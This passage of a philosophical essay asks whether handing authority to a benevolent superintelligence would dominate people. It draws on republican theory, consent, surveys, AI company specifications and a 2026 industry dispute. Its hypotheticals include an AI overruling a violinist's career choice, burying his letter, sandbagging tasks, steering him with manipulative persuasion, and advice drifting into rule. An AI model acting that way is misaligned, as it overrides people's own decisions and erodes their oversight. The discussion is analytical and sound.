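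Those effects depend on some doubt about the AI's motives. People who knew that it was perfectly benevolent would have no reason to fear it and nothing to gain by flattering it. But they would still depend on its permission. The comparison with dogs is least exact here, because a dog has no career for its owner to veto. The violinist might play in the orchestra for thirty years with the AI's approval, knowing that it could have stopped him at any time. Some people would hate that and others would rarely think about it. On Pettit's theory, both groups are equally unfree, in the same way that a slave is unfree even if he is content.

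### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could intervene in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope there is no God, even one who never intervenes. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, including people who don't believe in God.

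Luck accepts that both God and a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that people should want to be completely free. In one of Luck's imagined futures, new technology makes people decadent, and they set out to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one that could act against them would intervene. Luck prefers the second AI, and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as is compatible with having a dominator that interferes only when interfering is right.

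A republican could accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Someone can also be glad that God exists without thinking that a company would be entitled to build a god and put it in charge of everyone else.

Luck's story is also not enough to justify a benevolent ruler, because the AI in it prevents a massacre, whereas the violinist threatens nobody. Luck's closest example of paternalism is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. But Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and doesn't argue that adults are like children in this respect.

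Sparrow and Luck therefore agree that a friendly superintelligence would make people less free, but disagree about how much that matters. Sparrow has to give up the idea that anyone who wants freedom must reject every dominator. A person can want his evenings free and still take a job with night shifts, and Sparrow himself allows that people might sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets. He can still argue that the loss of freedom is a very large drawback, which people who list the benefits of superintelligence seldom count.

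Luck has to give up the premise that people should want to be free without qualification. His argument then depends on the dominator interfering only for the right reasons, and he is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet that condition.

### An AI that cannot act against people's interests

Sparrow admits that an AI certain never to want to harm people pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks it would still dominate people because it could harm them if it wanted to. He says it would preserve human freedom only if it were unable to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it impossible to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would really be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people are incapable of wanting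 to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

Suppose engineers build an AI that cannot act against the violinist's real interests. If medicine is in fact better for him, the AI can still refuse to process his withdrawal from medical school, and he cannot stop it. Pettit's definition requires power to follow people's interests as they judge them, so this AI dominates him. Sparrow therefore concedes too much when he suggests that such a limit would keep people free.

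The engineers could instead make the AI unable to overrule the violinist's own judgement of his interests. It would then not dominate him, but this would defeat the purpose of letting it decide because it knows better. An AI that is incapable of harming people can still dominate them if it can overrule them.

A few engineers would also have chosen the limit, and if nobody could change it later, the violinist would be living under a choice they made for him.

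### Kant, Berlin and Estlund

Pettit objects to unchecked power whatever its holder does with it, while Immanuel Kant objected specifically to paternalism. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant described a government that treats its subjects as a father treats children too young to know what is good for them, and called it the greatest despotism imaginable. He argued that each person has a right to seek happiness in his own way, provided he leaves others the same freedom. Adults have this right because they can set their own aims, even if they are bad at finding happiness, and they could still set those aims if a much cleverer being existed.

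Kant also denied, in the same essay, that subjects may rebel even against a tyrant, so he would not share Sparrow's view that freedom depends on being able to overthrow the ruler. Kant's objection to paternal government might not apply to the night watchman described earlier, which would only prevent force and fraud. The watchman would still dominate people on Pettit's account, because a machine strong enough to stop every war could also stop the violinist.

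In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned about informed preferences. He described thinkers who divide a person into an everyday self, with the wishes he actually has, and a "real" self that is rational and wants what is good. A ruler who accepts this division can force people to do things while claiming to carry out their own will. Berlin granted that coercing someone for his own good may sometimes benefit him, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a person would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

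An AI that told the violinist "you would regret this, so I am stopping you" would at least admit that it was overruling him. If it claimed to be doing only what he really wanted, it would treat his protests as further proof that he didn't know his own mind. The AI might even be right about what he would want if he were fully informed, but it would still be making the actual violinist sit through anatomy lectures against his will.

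Berlin thought of liberty mainly as the absence of interference, and accepted that an autocrat might leave his subjects much of it. He would probably have disagreed with Sparrow about a superintelligence that held unlimited power and never used it. Sparrow suspects that seeing liberty as the absence of interference is one reason people worry so much about making AI friendly and so little about the power it would have. He adds that this view suits the technology companies and investors who fund much of the work, since they already have great power over the people who use their products.

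David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), separates three claims in the case for rule by the wise: that political questions have better and worse answers, that some people know the answers better than others, and that their knowledge entitles them to rule. He is willing to grant the first two but rejects the third. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor who is right about a man's diet does not gain the authority to remove food from his home. Under Raz's thesis, by contrast, better judgement can create authority on at least some subjects.

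Estlund argues that authority must be justifiable to everyone with a reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A superintelligence might weaken this objection in a way no bishop or professor could, by curing so many diseases that no reasonable person still doubted its superiority in medicine. But people could still disagree about whether it understood marriage or music better than they did, because they would also disagree about what counts as getting those things right.

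### Who could agree to a handover

Consent would answer many of these objections, much as a patient's consent makes an operation surgery rather than assault. But a patient consents only for himself, and nobody has the authority to consent for the whole human race.

John Locke argued in 1689 that a legislature may not transfer its power to make laws to anyone else, because the people gave it the power to make laws and not to choose new lawmakers. By this reasoning, a government could not authorize a superintelligence to make laws for the country it governs. An AI company has an even weaker claim to grant that authority, since its customers have agreed only to its terms of service.

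A referendum would be better, but a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes. Those people usually have reason to accept the result because they can try again at the next election, but a vote to hand over power for good would remove that reason. The winners also couldn't treat the losers' continued presence as agreement, because a superintelligence that governed the whole world would leave people nowhere else to go. David Hume compared inferring consent from presence to telling a man who wakes up at sea that he has accepted the captain's authority by not jumping overboard.

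Handing control to a superintelligence might wrong people even if everyone agreed to it. John Stuart Mill wanted adults to be free to make their own mistakes, but he would not let anyone sell himself into slavery. He argued that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, which selling himself would destroy. His argument would apply to a permanent handover, but not to one that people could end whenever they wanted, if such a handover is possible.

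Estlund offers defenders of handover an argument that doesn't require actual consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. Estlund thinks the passenger is bound to obey even if he refuses to accept the attendant's authority, because it is wrong of him to refuse. Someone might argue that refusing the authority of an AI that could save millions of lives would be wrong in the same way. This is plausible for an emergency, such as a pandemic that spreads faster than governments can act. But the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive and never extends to what the passenger does for a living.

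Later generations could not have agreed to anything in a referendum held before they were born. The median age of the world's population is about 31, and if it stays near that, about half of the people alive 31 years after a referendum will have been born since the vote. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his grown children. Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living.

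People inherit laws they never chose, so a lack of consent can't by itself rule out handing power to an AI. But in a democracy they also inherit the power to change those laws. A decision against a handover would affect later generations too, perhaps by leaving them with wars that an AI would have prevented. Those generations could still choose a handover, though, whereas people born after a permanent one could not reverse it.

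### What people say in surveys

Several organisations have asked people how much authority AI should have. Pew Research Center (2025) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* both report surveys of American adults. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) describes a third American poll, by Blue Rose Research. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* covers likely voters under 40. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed people in 69 countries.

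| Survey and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025, 2,505 US adults | How much of a role should AI play in "making decisions about how to govern the country"? | Big role 4%, small role 23%, no role 60%, not sure 13% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 US adults | Will AI ever reach a point where "you would trust it to make important decisions for you"? | Yes 13%, no 54%, not sure 33% |
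| Rasmussen Reports, October–November 2025, 1,496 likely US voters aged 18–39 | Support for taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions | Support 41%, oppose 49%, not sure 10% |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026, 5,154 US adults | May AI make the final decision, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Fewer than 10% would allow it |
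| Blue Rose, reported by Teslo in November 2026, just over 2,000 US adults | Views on a world run by superintelligent AI, and on who should make major decisions | 59% reject living in such a world; 68% want humans to make all major decisions |
| CIP, Global Dialogues Round 9, 1,103 people | Should AI decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans? | Never: 65.8% |

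Most of these answers don't show whether people object to AI rule in principle or just doubt that AI would rule well. Pew's figures suggest that doubts about competence play a part. In August 2024, 63% said they would never trust AI with important decisions. By 2025 that share had fallen nine points and the share who weren't sure had risen ten, while the share who said they would trust it stayed at 13%. Answers also varied widely by subject, with 31% wanting AI to play a big role in developing medicines and 73% wanting it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

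CIP's question is the most relevant to a perfect benefactor because it asked people to assume that the AI was more accurate. About two-thirds said it should never make the rules, though some may not have accepted that assumption. When CIP asked how they would like their community's decisions handled, only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide for them and 8.4% a human. About half wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. So they seem to object to anyone else deciding, human or machine, which is close to Pettit's view.

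They also endorsed a reason that none of the philosophers gives. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans are affected and the AI is not. A benevolent AI would care what happened to people but wouldn't have to live with the results. CIP recruited its participants online, and two-thirds were under 35, so their answers don't represent the world's population.

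The Rasmussen poll is the exception, with young voters almost evenly divided. In the same poll, 35% said they would let an AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. The respondents' youth may explain some of the difference from Pew's results, but so may the wording, since Rasmussen asked about taking power away from politicians.

### Teslo, Zhou and the powers people already live under

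Two essays of November 2026 brought these objections to a wider audience. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo describes people after a handover as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and struggles to see what democracy would mean there. In the essay on the Blue Rose poll, Teslo adds that people have leverage today because banks, juries, power plants and water systems depend on them. Sparrow's argument leaves out this leverage. Citizens can check a government partly because it needs their work and taxes, and a government run by superintelligent machines might need neither.

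Zhou, writing while expecting a daughter, wanted to put "I do not consent" on the record. He also denies that a perfect benefactor is possible. In his view, every person and every society is a coalition of competing wills, and no ruler can satisfy them all. He argues that a permanent peace between them would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. The violinist wants both security and music, and an AI that settled that conflict for him would be taking sides. Courts and parliaments also take sides, and an AI might find fairer compromises than they do. Zhou's argument is much stronger against settlements that nobody can reopen.

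Defenders of handover can answer that people already live under powers they cannot check. Sparrow himself observes that many women and many employees know what it is like when someone can make trouble for them on a whim. Nearly half of CIP's respondents said a main barrier to having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the Rasmussen poll and is alarmed by its results, thinks many young voters consider their institutions so broken that AI could hardly do worse.

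This answer works well for people who are badly off now. A dissident in a police state would exchange a cruel master for a kind one, and the new master might also protect people from violent husbands and corrupt officials. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, so a republican should count these gains. In a passage Luck quotes, he wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he wanted.

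The answer is less convincing for someone with a vote, a trade union and a passport. The powers over such a person are limited and compete with one another. An employee can resign, and a bad president eventually leaves office or dies, but a superintelligence in charge of everything would have no rivals and would never have to die. People who have too little say could also be given more. In CIP's survey, 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining how a community decision would affect their household, would make them more likely to participate.

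## The case for an assistant that knows more and leaves decisions to people

About half of the people in CIP's survey wanted to make their community's decisions themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Many people who work on AI want the same arrangement with a superintelligence. It would tell people everything it knows that is relevant to their choices, and they would keep the authority to choose.

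In principle, governments already work this way. An official who has spent twenty years on pensions knows far more about them than a new minister, but the minister signs the order and answers for it. The official can argue against the policy until the minister decides, and must then carry it out properly. The main difficulty is that a clever official can end up making a weak minister's decisions.

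### How it would work for the violinist

Suppose the violinist tells his AI to withdraw him from medical school. The AI replies that it estimates about an 80% chance he will regret this by forty. It explains that most players like him leave provincial orchestras within ten years, usually over money, and that he has often said he wants children. It adds that it can't tell how much he would miss playing. Then it suggests asking the medical school to hold his place for a year while he tries a season with the orchestra.

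He thinks about it over a weekend, decides that a half-hearted season would be worse than none, and tells the AI to go ahead. The AI still believes he is making a mistake, but it fills in the withdrawal form correctly, sends it that afternoon, and starts looking for a flat near the concert hall.

Giving him the final say isn't enough, because the AI could still control the outcome while he made every decision himself. It could repeat its warning every morning until he gave in. It could choose the arguments most likely to persuade him over the ones most likely to inform him, or fail to mention a better-paid orchestra that was also hiring. It could also carry out his decision badly, by sending his acceptance to the orchestra an hour after the deadline.

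Askell and Carlsmith address the last of these tricks in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to have. They say that if Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. It should never do poor work while implying that it can do no better. In their example, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns, but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way.

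### Why stop at advice

One reason to stop at advice is that it may deliver most of the benefit. In the invented figures used earlier, obedience added only five points to what good advice achieved.

People who ignore the AI can also reveal its mistakes. Millions of people would consult the same system, or close copies of it. Suppose it underestimates how much people mind living far from their parents. If it decided where everyone lived, everyone would be subject to the same error, and there would be nobody to compare them with. If one person in ten ignored its advice and stayed near home, their lives would be evidence that it was wrong. Mill defended "experiments of living" in *On Liberty* (1859) on similar grounds. The argument gets weaker as the AI gets better, but it still has some force unless the AI is infallible.

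The arrangement also largely answers Pettit's and Sparrow's objections about domination. An assistant that the violinist can overrule and dismiss doesn't dominate him, although the company that runs it might.

If the assistant leaves decisions to people, some people will die who would have lived under a benevolent ruler. A woman with a treatable cancer, for example, will understand a perfect explanation of the operation and still refuse it. Defenders of the assistant have to accept this, as doctors already do. In most countries, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses.

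### When the assistant may refuse

Almost everyone who holds this position lets the assistant refuse to help someone harm other people. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to advise a person who asks how to get unsupervised access to children. They also don't want it to give real help with making dangerous chemicals, even to a user who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping the occasional malicious user is too high. They say Claude needn't explain a refusal but should be open about refusing, as a "transparent conscientious objector".

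Refusing to help someone is much milder than stopping them. If the AI won't send the violinist's withdrawal form, he can send it himself. But if universities came to accept forms only from AI assistants, a refusal would stop him from withdrawing. So the more people have to rely on AI to get things done, the fewer grounds it should have for refusing in matters that concern only the user.

Impaired judgement justifies a delay more easily than a refusal. If the violinist sends his instruction at three in the morning, drunk, after a row with his father, the AI can wait until breakfast and ask again. As in Mill's bridge example, the purpose of the delay is to find out whether the choice is really his. The signs of impairment have to be independent of what he chose, because an AI that counted his preference for the orchestra as a symptom could delay him for ever.

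The case is harder when a clear-headed person chooses serious harm for himself. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks it to. Read broadly, this would let an assistant block nearly every important personal decision, because surgery and parenthood are irreversible too. But they also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", which suggests that the violinist has the right to ruin his own career.

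### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages on what to do when a model thinks its user is wrong. On the violinist, the two companies would largely agree:

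| Subject | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them" | A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse" |
| Long-term interests | Claude should give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing", and avoid fostering reliance the person wouldn't endorse on reflection | The model can point out a likely regret, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision |
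| Human agency | Users have a right to make decisions about their own lives | The model should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Oversight | Claude shouldn't undermine people with proper authority to check it, even when it is confident in its own reasoning | The model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any sign that it is misaligned |

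These are statements of intent, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match them.

The companies disagree about whether the assistant should be benevolent. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help people because it cares about them, and hope it will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". OpenAI, in an explanation of the Model Spec written before the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Its models should follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

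Anthropic's approach gives an assistant a motive to overrule people. An AI that cares about the violinist and foresees his regret has a reason to bury the letter, and only its other values keep it from doing so. OpenAI's approach removes much of that motive but brings back the risk, described earlier, of an AI that complies when someone in authority wants to do harm. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened the gap between the two approaches. In it, OpenAI shortened or removed sections that told its models to love humanity and be curious, and classed them as style guidance. He considers this a mistake because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

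The documents also give different reasons for keeping people in charge. Askell and Carlsmith rank oversight above ethics "during the current period of AI development" because training is imperfect and a given version of Claude could have bad values without anyone knowing. That reason would no longer apply if people could be sure its values were good. Their respect for a user's choices would remain, so even a Claude they trusted completely should let the violinist go. But they are more open to a later change in who directs society. The Model Spec passage Mowshowitz quotes is firmer in saying that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency, even if it chooses well.

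Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made the difficult cases easy to decide. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email, and hardly anyone would mind an assistant asking "are you sure?" in that case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples, like this one, have answers so obvious that a model learns nothing from them about harder choices. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. The legal-affairs site Lawfare uses the phrase "Claude, weigh these, good luck" to sum up the company's advice on weighing competing values.

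Lawfare also observes that the constitution's values are those of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies and centre on the autonomous individual. In many families a son's career is partly his parents' business, and an assistant that always asks what *he* wants treats the decision as his alone. The violinist can tell the AI to give his parents' views as much weight as his own, which partly answers the objection but doesn't help parents who think the choice was never his to delegate.

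### The dispute of November 2026

In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on the AI industry's belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society, which he calls the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this belief because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball said he despised the consensus. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from the lecture, appeared on OpenAI's blog on 18 November with a note that the views were his own.

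Ball argues against inevitability on the grounds that the predictions have been wrong so far. He thinks someone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't settle where things are heading, because companies can take years to reorganise around a new technology, and until recently AI wasn't good enough to run a company.

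A week later the argument became a dispute between companies. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and didn't say how many employees held this view. Mills also mentioned an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

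Mills contrasted this with recent remarks by Anthropic's rivals. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a *New York Times* conference that month, according to the *Newsweek* article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

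Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy and wrote that neither greater efficiency nor greater security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Axios stood by its story. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

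Amodei's main point was that Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end. He rejects the first and has "mixed" views on the second, which covers tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Some distinction like this is unavoidable, because people already let AI make decisions constantly. Mowshowitz points out that his own AI makes them when it writes code for him.

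But an AI that performs enough tasks can end up governing. An AI that assesses one claim for disability benefits, under rules that a parliament wrote and with an appeal to a human judge, is completing a task. If it assesses every claim in the country, drafts the rules and hears the appeals, it governs disabled people, even though each step looks like office work. The two cases differ in who sets the aims and whether anyone can reverse the result. Amodei insists on democratic control, which suggests that he would agree, but the word "task" doesn't capture this difference.

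### Whether Amodei's denial fits the record

Williams doesn't accept the denial. He draws on Amodei's own writing and also argues that other leaders at Anthropic have supported handover much more explicitly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his previous remarks on the subject.

Mills had collected several of those remarks. In February 2026 he said people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". The same month he said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to human assistants. In an essay that year he described a possible economy in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think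 "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values.

Amodei has said that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better. Mowshowitz, who doesn't admire any company's plan, judges that the denial matches everything else he knows Amodei has said in public. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was the "god in a box" slide. It comes from a 2023 presentation, and he doubts it went through full corporate approval.

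Most of the remarks fit Amodei's distinction reasonably well, since a laboratory can take orders from an AI even if the country doesn't. The exception is the remark about the economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and an AI that did so by its own judgment would be ruling. But Amodei offered this as one possibility among others, so he was willing to consider such a future but didn't necessarily want it. His denial also doesn't establish what other people at Anthropic believe.

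Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, thinks the quarrel misses the point. He argues that nobody voted for machines that replace people, or would if they could, so a company racing to build them can't claim to respect democracy. If he is right, the same is true of Wang's and Altman's companies.

### Whether advice would turn into rule

The main objection to this kind of assistant is that the arrangement wouldn't last. Mowshowitz, who presses this objection hardest, thinks the alternatives to handover are either worse or "severely unstable". If the AI's advice is always better than people's own judgment, those who follow it will outcompete those who don't, and eventually everyone will follow it.

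In the earlier case, two companies have the same AI, but only one has a manager approve each step. Suppose they run ships, and rerouting one takes twelve decisions in a row. The manager at the first company needs an hour for each, while the AI at the second makes all twelve in a minute. When a storm closes a port, the second company's ships have taken every free berth in the next one before the first company's manager reaches the third decision. His review doesn't make up for the delay, because by assumption every change he makes is for the worse. If the company tells him to approve faster, he will soon approve everything without reading it, and the AI will be making the decisions while he only signs them.

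Habit can have the same effect without any competition. If the violinist keeps overruling the AI and regretting it, he may stop reading its reasons. He may also get worse at deciding from lack of practice.

AI companies themselves show how quickly people hand work over to AI. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude was already writing more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Writing code on request is a task in Amodei's sense, and people may still be choosing what to build. But as the amount of code grows, people can read a smaller share of it.

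Ball thinks the instability has a deeper cause, the loss of leverage that Teslo also fears. In the essay that launched OpenAI's Intelligence Age blog, Ball argues that once a state no longer needs willing soldiers, officials and taxpayers, people could keep voting while losing their power. A rule that AI may only advise would then be one of James Madison's "parchment barriers", which hold only while someone is strong enough to enforce them.

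Defenders of the assistant can reply that always taking advice isn't the same as being ruled. A patient who has taken every pill her doctor recommended can still refuse the next one. Advice becomes rule when the consequences of refusing are too severe, or when people no longer understand what they would be refusing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this loss of understanding. In comments that Castro quotes, he imagines that in five, ten or twenty years people will have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science.

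How much people lose by refusing to let the AI decide depends on the kind of decision. If the violinist chooses his own wife, or lives in a town the AI advises against, he suffers for any mistakes, but no rival will replace him because of them. Companies and armies that refuse are much more likely to lose to rivals. An assistant that leaves decisions to people could therefore last a long time in private life even if it failed in shipping, and private life is where paternalism does most of its damage.

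Competition also exerts less pressure where the same rule binds everyone, as the quota did in the fishery. European law limits lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel on most days, and firms can obey without going bankrupt because their competitors have to obey too. A law could similarly require a person to spend a minimum amount of time on certain decisions. It would work well inside a country with honest inspectors, but it would be much harder to enforce between countries that suspect each other. The decisions with the most at stake, such as when to fire a missile, are also the ones where an hour's delay does the most harm.

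### Slower development and real choices

Slower development would give people time to make such rules. Amodei wrote in his reply that society may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next generation of AI, because the systems could otherwise improve faster than people can control or adapt to them. He would also accept slowing some uses of AI so people can adjust to losing their jobs. The companies may find it hard to slow down voluntarily. Teslo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. The safety organisation Apollo Research wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that somebody outside can at least see a handover coming.

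A slowdown doesn't remove the pressure to defer, so it helps only if people use the time to build something. Ball's proposals are the most developed from people in the industry. He wants individuals to keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes costs security or economic growth. This answers the shipping example, because a society can decide to accept slower ships. He wants the law to stop any company or small group from dominating the rest, by setting powers against one another as the American founders did. When an AI does something that could seriously affect bystanders, he wants people to be able to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.

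Tracing an action to someone helps assign blame, but it doesn't give that person a real choice. Suppose a town council has to pass a budget. If an AI presents one budget for a yes-or-no vote, the councillors will approve it, because none of them could write a better one. If it presents three, and explains that one favours the schools, one the elderly and one low taxes, they can choose between priorities without needing to be good at accounting. A second AI from another supplier could check that the first hadn't deliberately made two of the three unattractive. The councillors would still know far less than either AI, but they would be doing the part of the job where knowledge matters least.

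This would be slower than letting the AI choose, and a neighbouring town that skipped the debate might get its roads mended first. Nobody can know in advance whether people would put up with that for fifty years. Ball allows that he could be wrong. He said at Harvard that many of the basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people. British law already requires every company to have at least one human director, but a company can meet that requirement with a director who signs whatever the AI gives him.

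## The case that real benevolence would restrain itself

A rule that reserves decisions for people is useless if nobody can enforce it. The fourth position avoids this problem by relying on the AI's own values. If running one's own life is part of a good life, a superintelligence that wanted people's lives to go well, and knew what that required, would leave them room to make their own decisions, even ones it expected to be bad. Parents do the same when they let a seventeen-year-old spend her savings on a car they think is a bad buy.

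Someone who thinks only pleasure matters will reject the argument's first step. An AI that shared this view would hold back only where people enjoyed deciding for themselves, and it might find it easier to make them stop wanting to decide. The argument therefore depends on a theory of well-being in which agency is valuable in itself.

### Agency as a good and agency as a limit

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose between real options and affect what happens. One can treat it as a good to weigh against others, such as health, money and friendship, or as a limit on what anyone may do to a person for that person's own benefit. Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

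The two views disagree about the violinist. Suppose the AI works out that a medical career would raise his well-being by 30 points (the numbers here are invented), and that the loss of agency from being overruled would lower it by 20. If agency is a good to be weighed against others, the AI should block his withdrawal from medical school, because he still comes out 10 points ahead. If agency is a limit on what the AI may do, it may not block him despite the gain, and may only tell him what it has found.

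Giving agency more weight doesn't solve the problem. If agency were worth 40 points, the AI would let the violinist go ahead, but it would overrule someone else whose mistake would do 50 points of harm. It might even overrule the violinist for the sake of agency. A doctor's salary and qualifications would probably give him more choices at age forty than a provincial orchestra would, so an AI maximizing his agency over his whole life could take away this one choice to give him many later ones.

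Treating agency as a limit has drawbacks too. An AI that observed the limit strictly would have to let a well-informed adult take up a drug that would leave him unable to choose almost anything within a year. Most people would want an exception for such a case, and whoever writes it has to say how bad the outcome must be for the exception to apply.

The argument for self-restraint supports only the weaker view, because it treats agency as a good that is part of a good life. An AI that simply wants people's lives to go well has no reason to observe a limit that leaves someone worse off overall. To observe such a limit, it would also need something like Kant's respect for each person's right to set their own aims, and it is possible to care about people a great deal without respecting them in this way.

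### Help that leaves the outcome open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, wrote a series of essays in the winter of 2008–09 on *fun theory*, about what would make life worth living if things went well. One of them, *Free to Optimize* (2009), describes two ways a much stronger helper can do harm. Its help can be so reliable that people stop using their own strength, as happens to some heirs of large trust funds. It can also cut the connection between what people choose and what happens to them.

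He illustrates the second danger with an AI whose goal is for someone to make at least $1 million. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the missing $250. The same AI would have given her the whole million if she had been going to do nothing all her life, so its help is less trivial than it looks. Another AI could give her $1 million however much she was going to earn, and leave her to earn as much more as she liked.

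| She earns | Total if the AI tops her up to $1 million | Total if the AI gives her a flat $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times larger than the $250, but it interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. An AI could interfere with the violinist's life the way the top-up interferes with hers. It could let him join the orchestra, then quietly arrange introductions, pay rises and a sympathetic conductor until he was exactly as content as he would have been as a doctor. Although he had the final say, his choice would have made no difference to how content he was.

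If an AI guarantees people a minimum level of welfare, their own choices stop mattering only below that level. Nearly everything in a person's life still depends on what that person does if the AI promises that nobody will starve, but very little does if it promises that nobody will ever be unhappy.

Yudkowsky bases his remedy on legal precedent, which he learned is meant to make the law predictable so that people can plan around it. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better rules and then not meddle. People pray to gods for exceptions, but they know gravity has none, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes. Under better rules, human cells might never turn cancerous, and people would decide for themselves what to do with their extra years.

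A reader replied that any rules worth having might be so complicated that they would amount to another mind running the world. Choosing the rules is also a problem if the AI can forecast how every person's life would go under each set, because in picking the rules it would pick the lives, just as the first AI picked the million. It could avoid this by choosing rules without looking at what they would do to particular people, or by describing several sets and letting people vote.

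### The Culture and *Deep Utopia*

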